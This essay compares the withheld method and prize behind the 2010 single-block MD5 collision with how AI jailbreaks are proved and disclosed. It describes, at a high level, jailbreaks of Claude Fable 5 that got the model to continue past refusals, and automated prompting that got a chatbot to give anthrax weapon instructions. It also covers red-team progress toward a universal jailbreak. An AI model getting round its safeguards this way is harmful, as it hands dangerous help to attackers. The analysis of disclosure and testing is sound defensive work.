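# Withholding an attack method while offering a prize: the 2010 MD5 collision and the disclosure of AI jailbreaks

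## Hash collisions, jailbreaks and ways of disclosing a flaw

In December 2010 the cryptographers Tao Xie and Dengguo Feng published two different 64-byte messages that have the same value under MD5, a widely used hash function. *Single-block collision attack on MD5* (Stevens, 2012) reports that they withheld their method "for security reasons" and offered a prize to the first cryptographer to find a different pair. People who find ways past the safeguards of AI systems now face a similar choice. They can show that a flaw exists, withhold the method they used to exploit it, and perhaps pay someone else to find the flaw again. Whether this is a good idea for a deployed AI model depends largely on how closely such a flaw resembles one in a hash function.

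### What a hash function is for

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which for MD5 is 128 bits. Rivest (1992), in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, called this value a "fingerprint" and intended it for digital signatures. Signing a large file directly is slow, so software computes the file's hash and signs that instead. People also use hashes to check files. A publisher posts a program's hash, and anyone who downloads the program can compute its hash and compare the two.

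A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash value. Collisions must exist, because there are far more possible files than 128-bit values, so the security of a hash function depends on nobody being able to find one. Stevens points out in *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks* that, for any hash function, a trivial program can output a collision at once if the colliding pair is already written into it. Cryptographers therefore call a hash function collision resistant when no known method finds collisions faster than blind search. Publishing a colliding pair shows that someone has found a collision, without necessarily revealing how.

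The danger is clearest with signatures. If two files share a hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. Hoffman and Schneier (2005), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, give the standard example. An attacker prepares two messages with the same hash, one promising $10 for a job and the other promising $10,000. The victim signs the $10 message, and the attacker moves the signature to the $10,000 message and demands the larger sum. Hoffman and Schneier add that a careful victim who kept the original message can produce it and show that the two hashes match, which practically never happens by accident. Automated systems are harder to protect, because there may be nobody watching who could object.

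The attacker in this story wrote both messages, and the need to do so limits what a collision can do. Finding a second file that matches the hash of one somebody else has already published is a much harder problem, called a second-preimage attack, and nobody has a practical one for MD5. Hoffman and Schneier therefore counted only signatures, including those on certificates (signed statements that tie a public key to a name), among the common uses that collisions threaten. Stevens records, however, that researchers showed in 2004 that collisions could also defeat integrity-checking software. This is possible when the person supplying the harmless version of a file has prepared the harmful one alongside it. MD5 still works for detecting accidental damage to a file, and Turner and Chen (2011), in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, continued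 to accept it for that purpose while ruling it out for signatures.

### Blocks, prefixes and the cost of a collision

MD5 reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes. It starts from a fixed, public 128-bit value and feeds that value and the first block into a routine called the compression function. The function produces a new 128-bit value, which goes back into it with the second block, and this repeats until the last block. The final value is the hash. MD5 pads every message before hashing it, even one that already fills its blocks exactly, so a 64-byte message has a second block that is entirely padding. Messages of equal length get the same padding, so if two 64-byte messages produce the same value after the first block, they have the same hash.

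The same reasoning shows that an attacker can add any shared text after a collision and the hashes will still match. It also explains why a single-block collision, between two 64-byte messages, was notable. The MD5 collisions that Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented in 2004 used two pairs of blocks. The first pair left a small, planned difference in the 128-bit value, and the second pair cancelled it. With only one block, the attacker has to introduce and cancel differences within a single call to the compression function.

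A collision's usefulness depends heavily on what may come before it. In an identical-prefix collision, the two files begin with the same text, differ in a short stretch of random-looking bytes, then continue identically, so an attacker cannot just write "$10" in one file and "$10,000" in the other. Researchers found ways round this for some file formats, and by 2006 they had pairs of Word and TIFF files that looked different on the screen, but Stevens judges that such demonstrations "did not form very convincing real world threats". In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker freely picks an opening for each file, then computes different endings that make the hashes match. Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger introduced this attack in 2007, and researchers used a later version to make a rogue certification authority, a false member of the group of organisations whose signatures web browsers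 trust. The single-block collision of 2010 is the weaker, identical-prefix kind.

Enough blind search can break any hash function, and finding a collision takes far fewer attempts than matching a given hash value. The birthday puzzle works the same way, with 23 people being enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Someone who has computed k hashes can compare every one with every other, which makes about k²/2 pairs. MD5 hashes are 128 bits long, so each pair matches with a probability of one in 2^128. Finding a collision therefore takes around 2^64 hashes (the exact average is about 1.25 times that), whereas matching a given value takes about 2^128 attempts. In 1992 Rivest conjectured that finding an MD5 collision would take about 2^64 operations, a figure known as the birthday bound, and a method counts as a collision attack if it needs fewer.

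Cryptographers state the work of finding a collision as a power of two, counted here in calls to MD5's compression function. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand, and adding twenty multiplies it by about a million, so published figures differ by more than they appear to. In *Fast Collision Attack on MD5*, Xie, Liu and Feng (2013) put their own single-block attack of 2010 at 2^47, Stevens's at 2^50 and a newer one at 2^41. Compared with the 2010 attack, Stevens's needs eight times the work and the newest needs one sixty-fourth. The table converts some of these exponents into waiting times for a hypothetical computer that makes about 17 million (2^24) calls a second. The table's first three figures come from Stevens's survey.

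| Attack on MD5 | Calls to the compression function | Time at 2^24 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search (birthday bound) | 2^64 | about 35,000 years |
| Chosen-prefix collision, 2009 | 2^39 | about 9 hours |
| Identical-prefix collision, 2009 | 2^16 | 1/256 of a second |
| Single-block collision, Stevens 2012 | 2^50 | about 2 years |
| Single-block collision, Xie and Feng 2010 | 2^47 | about 97 days |
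| Single-block collision, Xie and colleagues 2013 | 2^41 | about 36 hours |

These are averages, and an attacker with many machines can shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. A low exponent also does not show what a collision can be used for. By 2009 an ordinary identical-prefix collision took almost no computation, and a chosen-prefix collision, the dangerous kind, took hours. The single-block attacks needed far more computation than identical-prefix collisions and were less useful than chosen-prefix ones. Anyone who wanted to forge a signature in 2010 already had better published methods, which bears on what Xie and Feng's secrecy protected.

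### Jailbreaks and the layers they have to pass

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes jailbreaks as strategies meant to extract harmful information from a model. Developers normally want a model to be generally helpful but to refuse certain requests, and the line between the two can be fine. Anthropic gives the example of its model Claude, which should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals.

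AI developers use several layers of protection to prevent harmful answers. They train the model to decline dangerous requests. They also add safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Staff and software review past conversations for patterns of misuse, which comes too late to stop the first harmful answer but may prevent later ones. Developers can also restrict who has access to a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the two shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

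No single layer of defence is expected to hold every time, so security engineers use several, and an attacker must beat them all. They call this defence in depth. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers alone cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its cybersecurity classifiers are deliberately set to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these blocked requests a safety margin. As a result, programmers are refused help with some reasonable work.

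Some jailbreaks barely count as jailbreaks because, given the safety margin, a user who gets past the classifier may obtain only an answer that the developer blocked out of caution. Anthropic put the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this class, including one that researchers at Amazon used to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the comparison with other models is the right sort of evidence, and outsiders who have the report can repeat it.

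Jailbreaks that reach behaviour the developer really means to prevent are more serious. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour, so an attacker who needs help with the next stage of a project must find another. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests with one technique. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a test for universal jailbreaks in which people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, trying to get answers to eight target questions. No attack produced answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that no universal jailbreak was within reach of those testers, but some attacks may still have produced useful answers to some of the questions. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

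The comparison with MD5 is imperfect. Anyone can quickly confirm a collision by computing two hashes, but deciding whether a model's answer is harmful, and how harmful, takes judgement. There is also no equivalent of the 2^47 figure for the effort needed to obtain that answer. MD5 is a fixed public algorithm, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain a classifier, so an attack may stop working within days.

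### Ways of disclosing a flaw

People in software security have argued for decades about what someone who finds a flaw should do next. Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from CERT/CC, which describes itself as the world's oldest coordinator of software vulnerabilities.

One option is non-disclosure, in which the finder tells nobody and hopes that attackers will not learn of the flaw. Companies may also like this because it spares them bad press. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, data on how well non-disclosure works are hard to find, since the flaws are hidden by definition. This seriously weakens the case for staying silent, because nobody can see when it has worked, and a failure may become known only after somebody has done damage.

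Under full disclosure, the other extreme, the finder publishes everything, often including working attack code, and sometimes without warning the maker of the product. Its defenders argue that users have a right to know about flaws in the products they rely on, and that users who know can press the maker to act. Other researchers can also reproduce the result, which a vaguer report may not allow. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* objects that publishing before anyone has reviewed the flaw or prepared a remedy exposes the public to attack.

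CERT/CC prefers coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Many people still call this "responsible disclosure", an older term that CERT/CC dislikes because it turns a practical problem into a question of who is good and who is bad. The agreed delay is called an embargo, and disputes are usually about its length. The developer wants time to build and test a fix, but users remain exposed without knowing it. If the developer never answers, the finder may publish anyway when the time is up, and this threat is much of the reason developers cooperate. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, warns against assuming that a longer embargo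 is safer. Attackers may find the same flaw independently, and each additional party told about it could leak it.

Partial disclosure means announcing that a flaw exists, with or without proof, while withholding the method. According to CERT/CC, the usual purpose is to slow attackers down until a fix is ready and in use, while telling users enough to protect themselves in the meantime. Partial disclosure is compatible with coordination, which settles who hears first and when, because a finder who coordinates can still leave out the attack code when publishing. Xie and Feng's announcement was an unusual partial disclosure because no fix for MD5 was on the way, and people could already have adopted replacements.

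The argument about users applies less directly to jailbreaks. A company that learns of a weakness in MD5 can stop using MD5, but the people whom a jailbroken model might harm are often not its users and can do little with the news that a jailbreak exists. The developer can act on that news, but needs the method to block the jailbreak. A partial disclosure that withholds the method from the developer as well as the public would therefore lose most of the benefit that CERT/CC has in mind.

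Any of these arrangements can involve money, as either a bug bounty or a challenge prize, which are easy to confuse. A bug bounty is a reward that a system's owner pays, directly or through someone else, for reports of flaws in the system. The owner doesn't know in advance what flaws will be found, and the report normally goes to the owner first. A challenge prize rewards a stated result. In 2010, the sponsors had already achieved that result themselves and were paying to see whether others could too. When Stevens did, he put his paper and source code on his website for anyone to download. Nobody could run an ordinary bounty for MD5 because Rivest had placed it in the public domain in 1992.

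## What Xie and Feng published, withheld and offered

### From an unfinished attack to a published pair

Xie and Feng raised the possibility of a single-block collision before they could show one. On 30 May 2009 they posted *How To Find Weak Input Differences For MD5 Collision Attacks*, a paper on finding better starting points for attacks on MD5, and kept revising it until the end of 2010.

An input difference is the pattern of bits in which two messages differ. The attacker chooses this pattern first, then searches for a message that collides with the one produced by applying the pattern to it. MD5's compression function processes each block in 64 steps, during which the computations for the two messages diverge and must match again by the end. This requires certain bits inside the computation to take particular values. Attackers can set the early ones by choosing the message carefully,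 but they must leave many of the later ones to chance, and each bit that comes out right only half the time doubles the expected work. A weak input difference is one that MD5 resists poorly because it leaves little to chance.

Xie and Feng reported that they had found hundreds of thousands of weak differences, many of them better than the one Wang's group had used in 2004. They wrote that an attacker could use one of these to find a collision in 2^10 (about a thousand) calls to the compression function, and another to find one in 2^20.96 (about two million). They also wrote that a practical one-block attack "is found to be possible". In the last paragraph of an earlier revision, they had described this attack as hopeful but unfinished work.

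Some of these figures may be unreliable. Xie and Feng claimed a 2^10 attack in 2009, but four years later Xie and colleagues presented a two-block attack with a complexity of 2^18, 256 times as much work, as the most efficient available. Stevens's survey doesn't list a 2^10 attack in its history of MD5, and gives 2^16 as the best figure from 2009 to 2020. Most likely, 2^10 was an estimate that never became a working attack. A reader in 2009 therefore had reason to wait for an actual colliding pair before believing in the one-block attack too.

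*Construct MD5 Collisions Using Just A Single Block Of Message* (2010) presented the colliding pair on 24 December 2010. The next day Xie and Feng revised their 2009 paper again, adding a note that said the collision implied a new attack technique, which they had already developed, and that existing techniques could not have produced the pair. They did not say what the new technique was. The "security reasons" that Stevens quotes could mean that they feared for particular systems that still relied on MD5, or for what other people might build on the technique. These two worries call for different evidence, and the second is much harder to rule out.

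### The prize and Stevens's answer

Xie and Feng offered US$10,000 to the first person to find a different 64-byte collision before 1 January 2013. Entrants had two years and the published pair as an example, but no description of how to find one.

Stevens posted his answer on 29 January 2012, thirteen months after the announcement and eleven months before the deadline. He had started from message differences other than Xie and Feng's. This is good evidence that he had not just worked backwards from their pair, since anyone could compare their two messages and read off the difference. His chosen difference placed few demands on the first 16 steps, which left room for his new collision-finding algorithm to satisfy the necessary conditions as far as step 22. Three tunnels, a known kind of shortcut for altering a message without spoiling the conditions it already meets, extended this to step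 25. The attack took an average of 2^49.8 calls to MD5's compression function.

Besides the paper and source code, Stevens's web page *Single-block collision for MD5* provides a ready-made Windows program and a colliding pair of messages. It lists the same MD5 hash for both messages but different hashes under SHA-1, another hash function, which confirms that the two files differ. Stevens withheld nothing that another researcher would need to repeat the work, and someone with no knowledge of cryptography could run the program.

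In a March 2012 talk, *Cryptanalysis of MD5 & SHA-1*, Stevens listed the challenge as "broken". In his doctoral thesis, *Attacks on hash functions and applications* (2012), he put "Winner of the $10,000-challenge" at the top of his honours, but he does not mention receiving any money there. Xie and colleagues discuss his entry in the abstract of their 2013 paper but do not mention paying him. It remains unclear whether he received the $10,000.

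### The argument over what was new

Xie and Feng replied on 30 March 2013, three months after the deadline, in the paper they wrote with Fanbao Liu. Xie and colleagues thanked Stevens for his hard work, then called it "a pity that he had not found even a better solution" than theirs. They now revealed that in 2010 they had "preserved" a second single-block attack and had been waiting for someone else to find it. They considered this attack the optimal one, and it needed only 2^41 calls.

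Xie and Feng, who judged Stevens's attack, were right to complain about its speed. They put the work for their original single-block attack at 2^47, so his needed about seven times as much, or eight times by their rounded figure of 2^50 for his attack. The attack they had withheld needed 1/64 of the work of their original and about 1/450 of the work of his.

It is much less clear that this was relevant to the prize. If the task was to find a different 64-byte collision, as the terms are usually given, Stevens did it, and the amount of computation he used did not matter. Stevens described the task slightly differently, as finding "a new different single-block collision attack". That requires a method as well as a pair, and he supplied both. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the challenge had been for "another completely new one", and did not think he had met it.

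Much depends on how strictly "completely" is read. Stevens chose new differences and wrote a new search algorithm, but he also used three tunnels discovered by others. Xie and colleagues may have wanted a break with existing methods, in which case the borrowed tools would count against him. That standard is harsh, because almost all work on MD5 since 2004, including Xie and Feng's own search for weak differences, follows the general approach of Wang's group, in which the attacker plans how a difference will develop and then searches for a message that obeys the plan.

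Entrants could hardly have aimed at the better attack, because only its discoverers knew it existed. Entrants may not have known how much computation the original attack took either. In his talk, Stevens gave the amount of computation for every other collision attack in his history of the shortest MD5 collisions, but beside the 2010 result he wrote "no details published". If the 2^47 figure was not yet public, he could not tell whether his attack was faster or slower than the one it was being measured against.

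In their 2013 paper, Xie and colleagues ended the secrecy by setting out a method for choosing the best input difference. They divided the conditions that a message must meet into strong ones, which are hard to satisfy, and weak ones, which are easier. They proved that under certain circumstances the strong conditions fall in only 24 of the 64 steps, then looked for the difference with the fewest strong conditions and the most freedom left in the message. This gave them the 2^41 attack, which may not be truly optimal. They also described their two-block attack, at 2^18, as the most efficient, but Stevens lists one from 2009 that takes a quarter of the work. The two groups may have counted the work differently, but "optimal" is best read as optimal by Xie and colleagues' own criteria.

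### The attacks that were already public

The strength of the security reason depends on what an attacker could do in December 2010 without Xie and Feng's help. Making some MD5 collision had been easy for years. De Weger (2006) announced in *MD5 collisions in one minute*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that his student Marc Stevens could typically make one in a minute on an ordinary PC, and that the source code and a finished program were available to download. Two years later, in *Could The 1-MSB Input Difference Be The Fastest Collision Attack For MD5?*, Xie, Liu and Feng (2008) started from the fact that a desktop computer could find a collision in about a minute and asked whether there was a faster way.

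By 2009 the work needed for an ordinary collision had fallen to 2^16 operations. Xie and Feng's attack took 2^47, about two billion times as many. The hypothetical computer in the earlier table would need 97 days to find one single-block collision, and in that time it could find about two billion ordinary ones. Xie and Feng's attack also took more work than the more dangerous chosen-prefix attack, though by a smaller factor.

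| Attack | Method public in December 2010 | Calls to the compression function | Work compared with the withheld attack | Shortest colliding files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-prefix, 2009 | Yes | 2^16 | about 2 billion times less | 128 bytes |
| Chosen-prefix, 2009 | Yes | 2^39 | 256 times less | more than 128 bytes |
| Short chosen-prefix, 2009 | Yes | 2^53.2 | about 74 times more | 128 bytes |
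| Single-block, Xie and Feng 2010 | No | 2^47 | the same | 64 bytes |

In 2010, someone who wanted to fool a program that checked files by their MD5 hashes could have used the identical-prefix attack, which took a fraction of a second, provided that the file format could be made to behave differently depending on a few random-looking bytes. Forging a signature on a document with different wording required a chosen-prefix collision. This also took much less computation than Xie and Feng's secret attack, which could not have replaced it. Actual attackers seem to have made the same choice. Stevens counts the Flame malware, whose makers forged a Microsoft signature that came to light in 2012, among the uses of chosen-prefix collisions.

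The better attack that Xie and Feng withheld does not change this comparison much. With a complexity of 2^41, it took four times as much computation as a chosen-prefix collision and about 33 million times as much as an ordinary one. Its speed therefore could not have been the reason for secrecy. If the new attack was dangerous to users of MD5, the danger had to come from its shorter collisions, the only respect in which it beat the public attacks.

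### What the missing 64 bytes were worth

Others had also been shortening collisions. On 2 June 2009, three days after Xie and Feng first posted their paper on input differences, *A Single Block Chosen Prefix Collision for MD5* (Stevens, 2009) presented a pair whose "main new feature is its shortness". It needed one block and a few extra bytes, whereas earlier chosen-prefix collisions had needed more than eight blocks of random-looking data and, more recently, a little over three.

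Because of those extra bytes, Xie and Feng could still claim a first in 2010. According to the figures in Stevens's talk, the 2009 attack used 80 bits (10 bytes) found by a birthday search, followed by a 64-byte collision block. The 10 bytes had to come at the end of a 64-byte block, so each file also needed an opening of at least 54 bytes. That made the smallest complete file 128 bytes long, the same length as an ordinary two-block collision. Xie and Feng's messages were half as long. They had no opening and differed only in the way the attack required.

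For most of what people signed or checked with MD5 in 2010, shortening a collision from 128 bytes to 64 made no difference. Programs, documents and certificates run to hundreds or thousands of bytes, so 128 bytes of random-looking data is about as easy to hide in them as 64. A shorter collision matters when the whole input is short, as with a password, a key or a fixed-size database record. Even then, the attacker must prepare both inputs and get some system to accept one of them, which rules out most of the obvious attacks.

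The best later example of what a short collision can do is a test on Facebook, described in *Hash chaining degrades security at Facebook* (Rivasseau, 2025). Rivasseau used two 72-character strings with the same MD5 hash, which Stevens had posted on Twitter in 2024. The strings contain only letters and digits and differ in one character. Rivasseau created a Facebook account with one string as its password, logged out, and was able to log in with the other every time.

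The cause was a decision that Facebook's engineers had described publicly in 2014. Facebook originally stored passwords as MD5 hashes. When it wanted something stronger, it did not have the original passwords to hash again, so the engineers applied newer functions to the existing MD5 hashes, first SHA-1 and later others. Each function takes the previous one's output as its input, so two passwords with the same MD5 hash also match after every later step.

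An ordinary two-block collision would not fit into 72 characters, so the case gives some support to the idea that shortness can matter. But the strings are longer than 64 bytes, so they are not an example of what Xie and Feng achieved, and Rivasseau does not report that Facebook refuses longer passwords. The ability to type the strings on a keyboard may have mattered as much as their length. Rivasseau also acknowledges that an attacker gains little. He could log in with the wrong password because he had chosen the right one himself. To enter someone else's account, he would have needed a string that matched an existing hash, which would take at least 2^123 attempts. The demonstration, which came fifteen years after Xie and Feng's announcement, is a reason to stop using MD5 for passwords, but it does not show a practical way to steal an account.

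### The best case for caution

The technique gives Xie and Feng a better defense than the 64-byte messages do. If it was as new as they believed, nobody in December 2010 could be sure how much it could be improved, and the complexity of the first version was a poor guide. The history in Stevens's survey supports this. The first public attack on MD5, in 2004, had a complexity of 2^40, and by 2009 researchers had reduced that to 2^16, a factor of about 17 million. Chosen-prefix collisions came to need about a thousand times less computation between 2006 and 2009. Xie and Feng also already knew a version of their own attack that was 64 times faster. It was therefore reasonable to expect that other people would soon make a published method far more powerful.

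Shortness had also mattered once before, when researchers relied on a shortened chosen-prefix collision to make a rogue certification authority in 2008. Combining their method with a new single-block technique might have produced a worse attack than either. It might also have helped against SHA-1, which cryptographers attack in broadly the same way and which a great many systems still trusted in 2010. The sources don't give either possibility as Xie and Feng's actual reason, and both are offered here as the strongest worries that someone in their position could have had.

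In 2009 Xie and Feng wrote that their large supply of weak differences greatly increased the probability of finding a second preimage, a match for a message that already exists. That would be a more serious danger than a collision. But any one difference is extremely unlikely to work on a message someone else has chosen, and even with several hundred thousand differences, the chance of success can remain extremely small. Nobody has turned such a collection into a practical attack. Whether or not the danger troubled Xie and Feng, they published the work in 2009.

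Later events do not support the larger fears. Stevens published a complete single-block attack in 2012, and Xie and colleagues published one that needed much less computation in 2013. In Stevens's survey, the best attacks for both general kinds of MD5 collision require as much computation in 2020 as in 2009. Publishing the methods made single-block collisions easier to compute but did not speed up the more useful attacks. That is hindsight, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives. The public also lost little when the method was withheld, since nobody needed it to know that MD5 should be abandoned. Turner and Chen ruled out MD5 for signatures a few months later without knowing the method.

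The prize is harder to reconcile with caution. Someone who thinks a technique is too dangerous to publish does not normally offer $10,000 to whoever discovers another like it. One possible reason is that a prize may reveal how close other people are to the secret. If an honest researcher finds it within a year or so, a dishonest one could probably do the same. But for this to work safely, the sponsor would want to receive the answer privately, and Stevens put his on the internet with a program that anyone could run. He had experience with such decisions from working on the rogue certification authority, and in his thesis he thanked colleagues for legal advice about publishing it. His decision to release everything suggests that at least one leading expert saw little risk in single-block collisions.

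In 2013, Xie and colleagues published an attack 64 times more efficient than the one Xie and Feng had withheld for security reasons in 2010. In the abstract, they discussed Stevens's result, the choice of differences and the number of conditions, but did not explain why the security reasons no longer applied.

### Priority and competition

Other explanations for keeping the method secret while offering a public prize fit parts of the record better than security does. All are inferences from what Xie and Feng published and when.

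One reason to withhold a method is priority. Scientists get credit for being first, and a colliding pair is nearly perfect evidence that its owners have succeeded. Keeping the method back then prevents rivals from improving on it while the discoverers continue to work. In December 2010 Xie and Feng had reason to think about rivals, since Stevens had come within a few bytes of a single-block collision in the same week that they first posted their 2009 paper. In their note of 25 December, they presented the pair as their first one-block collision and added that current techniques could not have produced it, which reads like a claim to priority. Feng had also belonged to the group that announced the first MD5 collisions in 2004 and explained its method only later.

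A contest among experts explains even more. From 2006 the record for finding an MD5 collision with the least computation passed back and forth between the same few people. Stevens lists himself among those who reached 2^32 in 2006, then gives his own 2^25 in 2007, 2^21 by Xie, Liu and Feng in 2008, and 2^16 by himself and several colleagues in 2009. Each new record reduced the computation at least sixteenfold. The two groups were plainly reading each other's work. In 2006 Stevens had called one of his papers *Fast Collision Attack on MD5*, and Xie and colleagues gave the same title to the 2013 paper in which they criticised him.

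Feng's group had also won such a prize, 10,000 Canadian dollars from a company called CertainKey for the collisions of 2004. The prize that he and Xie offered had a deadline, an undisclosed best answer and a verdict on the entries, so it looks more like a puzzle set by people who know the solution than a precaution against crime. Xie and colleagues practically described it that way when they wrote that they had hoped someone would find what they had preserved. Their disappointment with Stevens makes sense if they were competitors hoping for a stronger opponent, but little sense if they were worried about security, because a slower attack would then have been the better outcome.

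Xie and Feng's security reason may still have been sincere. People can want to be first, enjoy a contest and also feel uneasy about publishing a new way to break something. They may also have changed their minds. By March 2013 Stevens's source code for a single-block attack had been public for fourteen months, so keeping their own attack secret no longer prevented anyone from having one.

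## Proving that a flaw exists without showing the method

Xie and Feng kept their method secret, but anyone could verify the collision by computing the MD5 hashes of the two 64-byte messages and comparing them. This takes a moment on any computer. People who find jailbreaks have no proof this simple to offer and must rely on substitutes.

### Why two short files were enough

A colliding pair is an exact proof because the two hashes must match in all 128 bits, and everyone who checks correctly will get the same answer. The proof is also permanent, because MD5 has not changed since 1992. Checking it does not require understanding the attack or trusting anyone who worked on it, and can be done with any of many independently written programs for computing MD5.

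Feng had already seen how strict this check is in 2004, when he and the rest of Wang's group got the byte order wrong in their first MD5 collisions. According to *MD5 collisions?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, the group contacted colleagues in China when it learned of the problem and had two entirely new collisions overnight. The writer concluded that nobody could now deny that the group could find collisions at will.

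Those overnight replacements were evidence of a fast method, which a single pair cannot provide. Xie and Feng's pair proved that they had found one collision, but not that it took the 2^47 calls they later reported. The small difference between its two messages did make luck an unlikely explanation, because messages that collide after a blind search differ in about half their bits, whereas a planned attack starts from a very small difference. Xie and Feng had spent 2009 looking for useful differences of one to three bits.

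The pair was also harmless in practice, because by 2010 attackers could already make as many collisions as they liked. Published collisions are not always harmless; in 2004, researchers fooled integrity-checking software with the pairs that Wang's group had just published.

Xie and Feng revealed the difference between their two messages, which is the starting point for an attack of this kind. They also revealed that a single-block collision could be found. Stevens chose other differences for his own attack, so knowing that such a collision was possible probably helped him more than knowing the difference they had used.

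### Screenshots and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

For a jailbreak, the closest equivalent to a colliding pair would be the prompt together with the model's answer. But the prompt is the method, and the answer may itself be dangerous. Finders therefore tend to publish screenshots or transcripts with the sensitive parts removed. These prove very little, because readers cannot tell whether the model wrote the text, how many attempts failed first, or whether the removed passages were accurate. Readers may still be able to use the remaining text to infer some of what was removed.

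A dispute in June 2026 shows that screenshots do little to settle whether a jailbreak is real. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator, an online figure known for jailbreaks, announced on X that the model had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted several screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

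Anthropic replied that the posts did not show a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous requests. Anthropic added that it had reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

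These objections need different kinds of evidence. Which model wrote an answer is a question of fact, but only Anthropic has the records. A user could mistakenly credit Fable 5 with another model's work, because Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. This rerouting also complicated results for testers who were not trying to break anything. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on one set of agent tasks Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say that rerouting explained Pliny's screenshots.

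An expert could judge from the full transcripts whether the information was dangerous, but whether Pliny's technique counts as a "jailbreak" depends on the definition. Getting a model to continue after it has refused defeats one layer of protection, so Pliny had some grounds for using the word. Anthropic was reserving it for attacks that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

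Outside observers had little way to check either side's account. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treated the bypass as a fact. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that nobody had independently verified either the claim or the denial. The second position is safer because Pliny's posts do not establish that the classifiers failed, and Anthropic's review of its own records could have found only the successful bypasses that its monitoring could recognise.

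### Live demonstrations and success rates

Someone who finds a flaw can prove it exists by performing the attack in front of witnesses. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), New York Times reporters describe watching such an attack at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Experts asked a chatbot how to make a weapon from anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own software to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

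Witnesses who see the refusal and the answer in one sitting have better evidence than a screenshot, and nobody has to publish the dangerous text. But reporters cannot judge whether the instructions would work. Readers have to trust both the reporters and the institute, and because they do not know which system was involved, they cannot check whether its developer has since fixed the flaw. The demonstration also reveals that persistent automated prompting defeated at least one system, though this would have surprised few people in the field.

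A single success is also weak evidence of how well an attack works. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. If a technique works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and would need about sixty attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An honest finder and an honest tester can therefore easily disagree about whether it works. Someone who publishes the only success from a thousand attempts, meanwhile, has a screenshot just as impressive as one from a technique that works every time.

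A useful claim therefore gives a success rate, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. Developers should describe their repairs in the same way. Anthropic did so when it said that a new classifier blocked one technique "in over 99% of cases", as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported. Even that figure can mislead, because if one attempt in a hundred gets through and attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account first.

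The claim also has to specify the model version, the classifiers in front of it and the date, since a developer can change a classifier without changing the product's name. Someone with the right expertise has to decide which answers count as successes, because an answer about explosives can sound alarming but be wrong, or be correct but already available in libraries.

### Reproduction by a trusted tester

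The finder can avoid many of these problems by giving the method privately to a trusted tester. The tester can run it many times, have specialists read the full answers, and publish the success rate without revealing the prompt. The public then has to trust the tester, but no longer has to decide whether to believe the finder or the developer.

The UK institute's statement about Fable 5 has some of the advantages of such a report. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a post of 9 June by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to test them. Davies wrote that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got malicious responses to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak could "sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic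 tool-calls", meaning harmful actions the model takes by operating other software.

The institute published no more proof than Pliny did, but its claim is much more credible because it came from a named public body whose job is to test models, and because Anthropic listed the institute among those it had worked with before the launch. Davies also worded the claim carefully, saying how long the work had taken, admitting that the longer attack worked only sometimes, and not claiming to have a universal jailbreak. But the post gave no success rate and did not explain what counted as a malicious response. A tester that depends on developers for early access may also hesitate to embarrass them.

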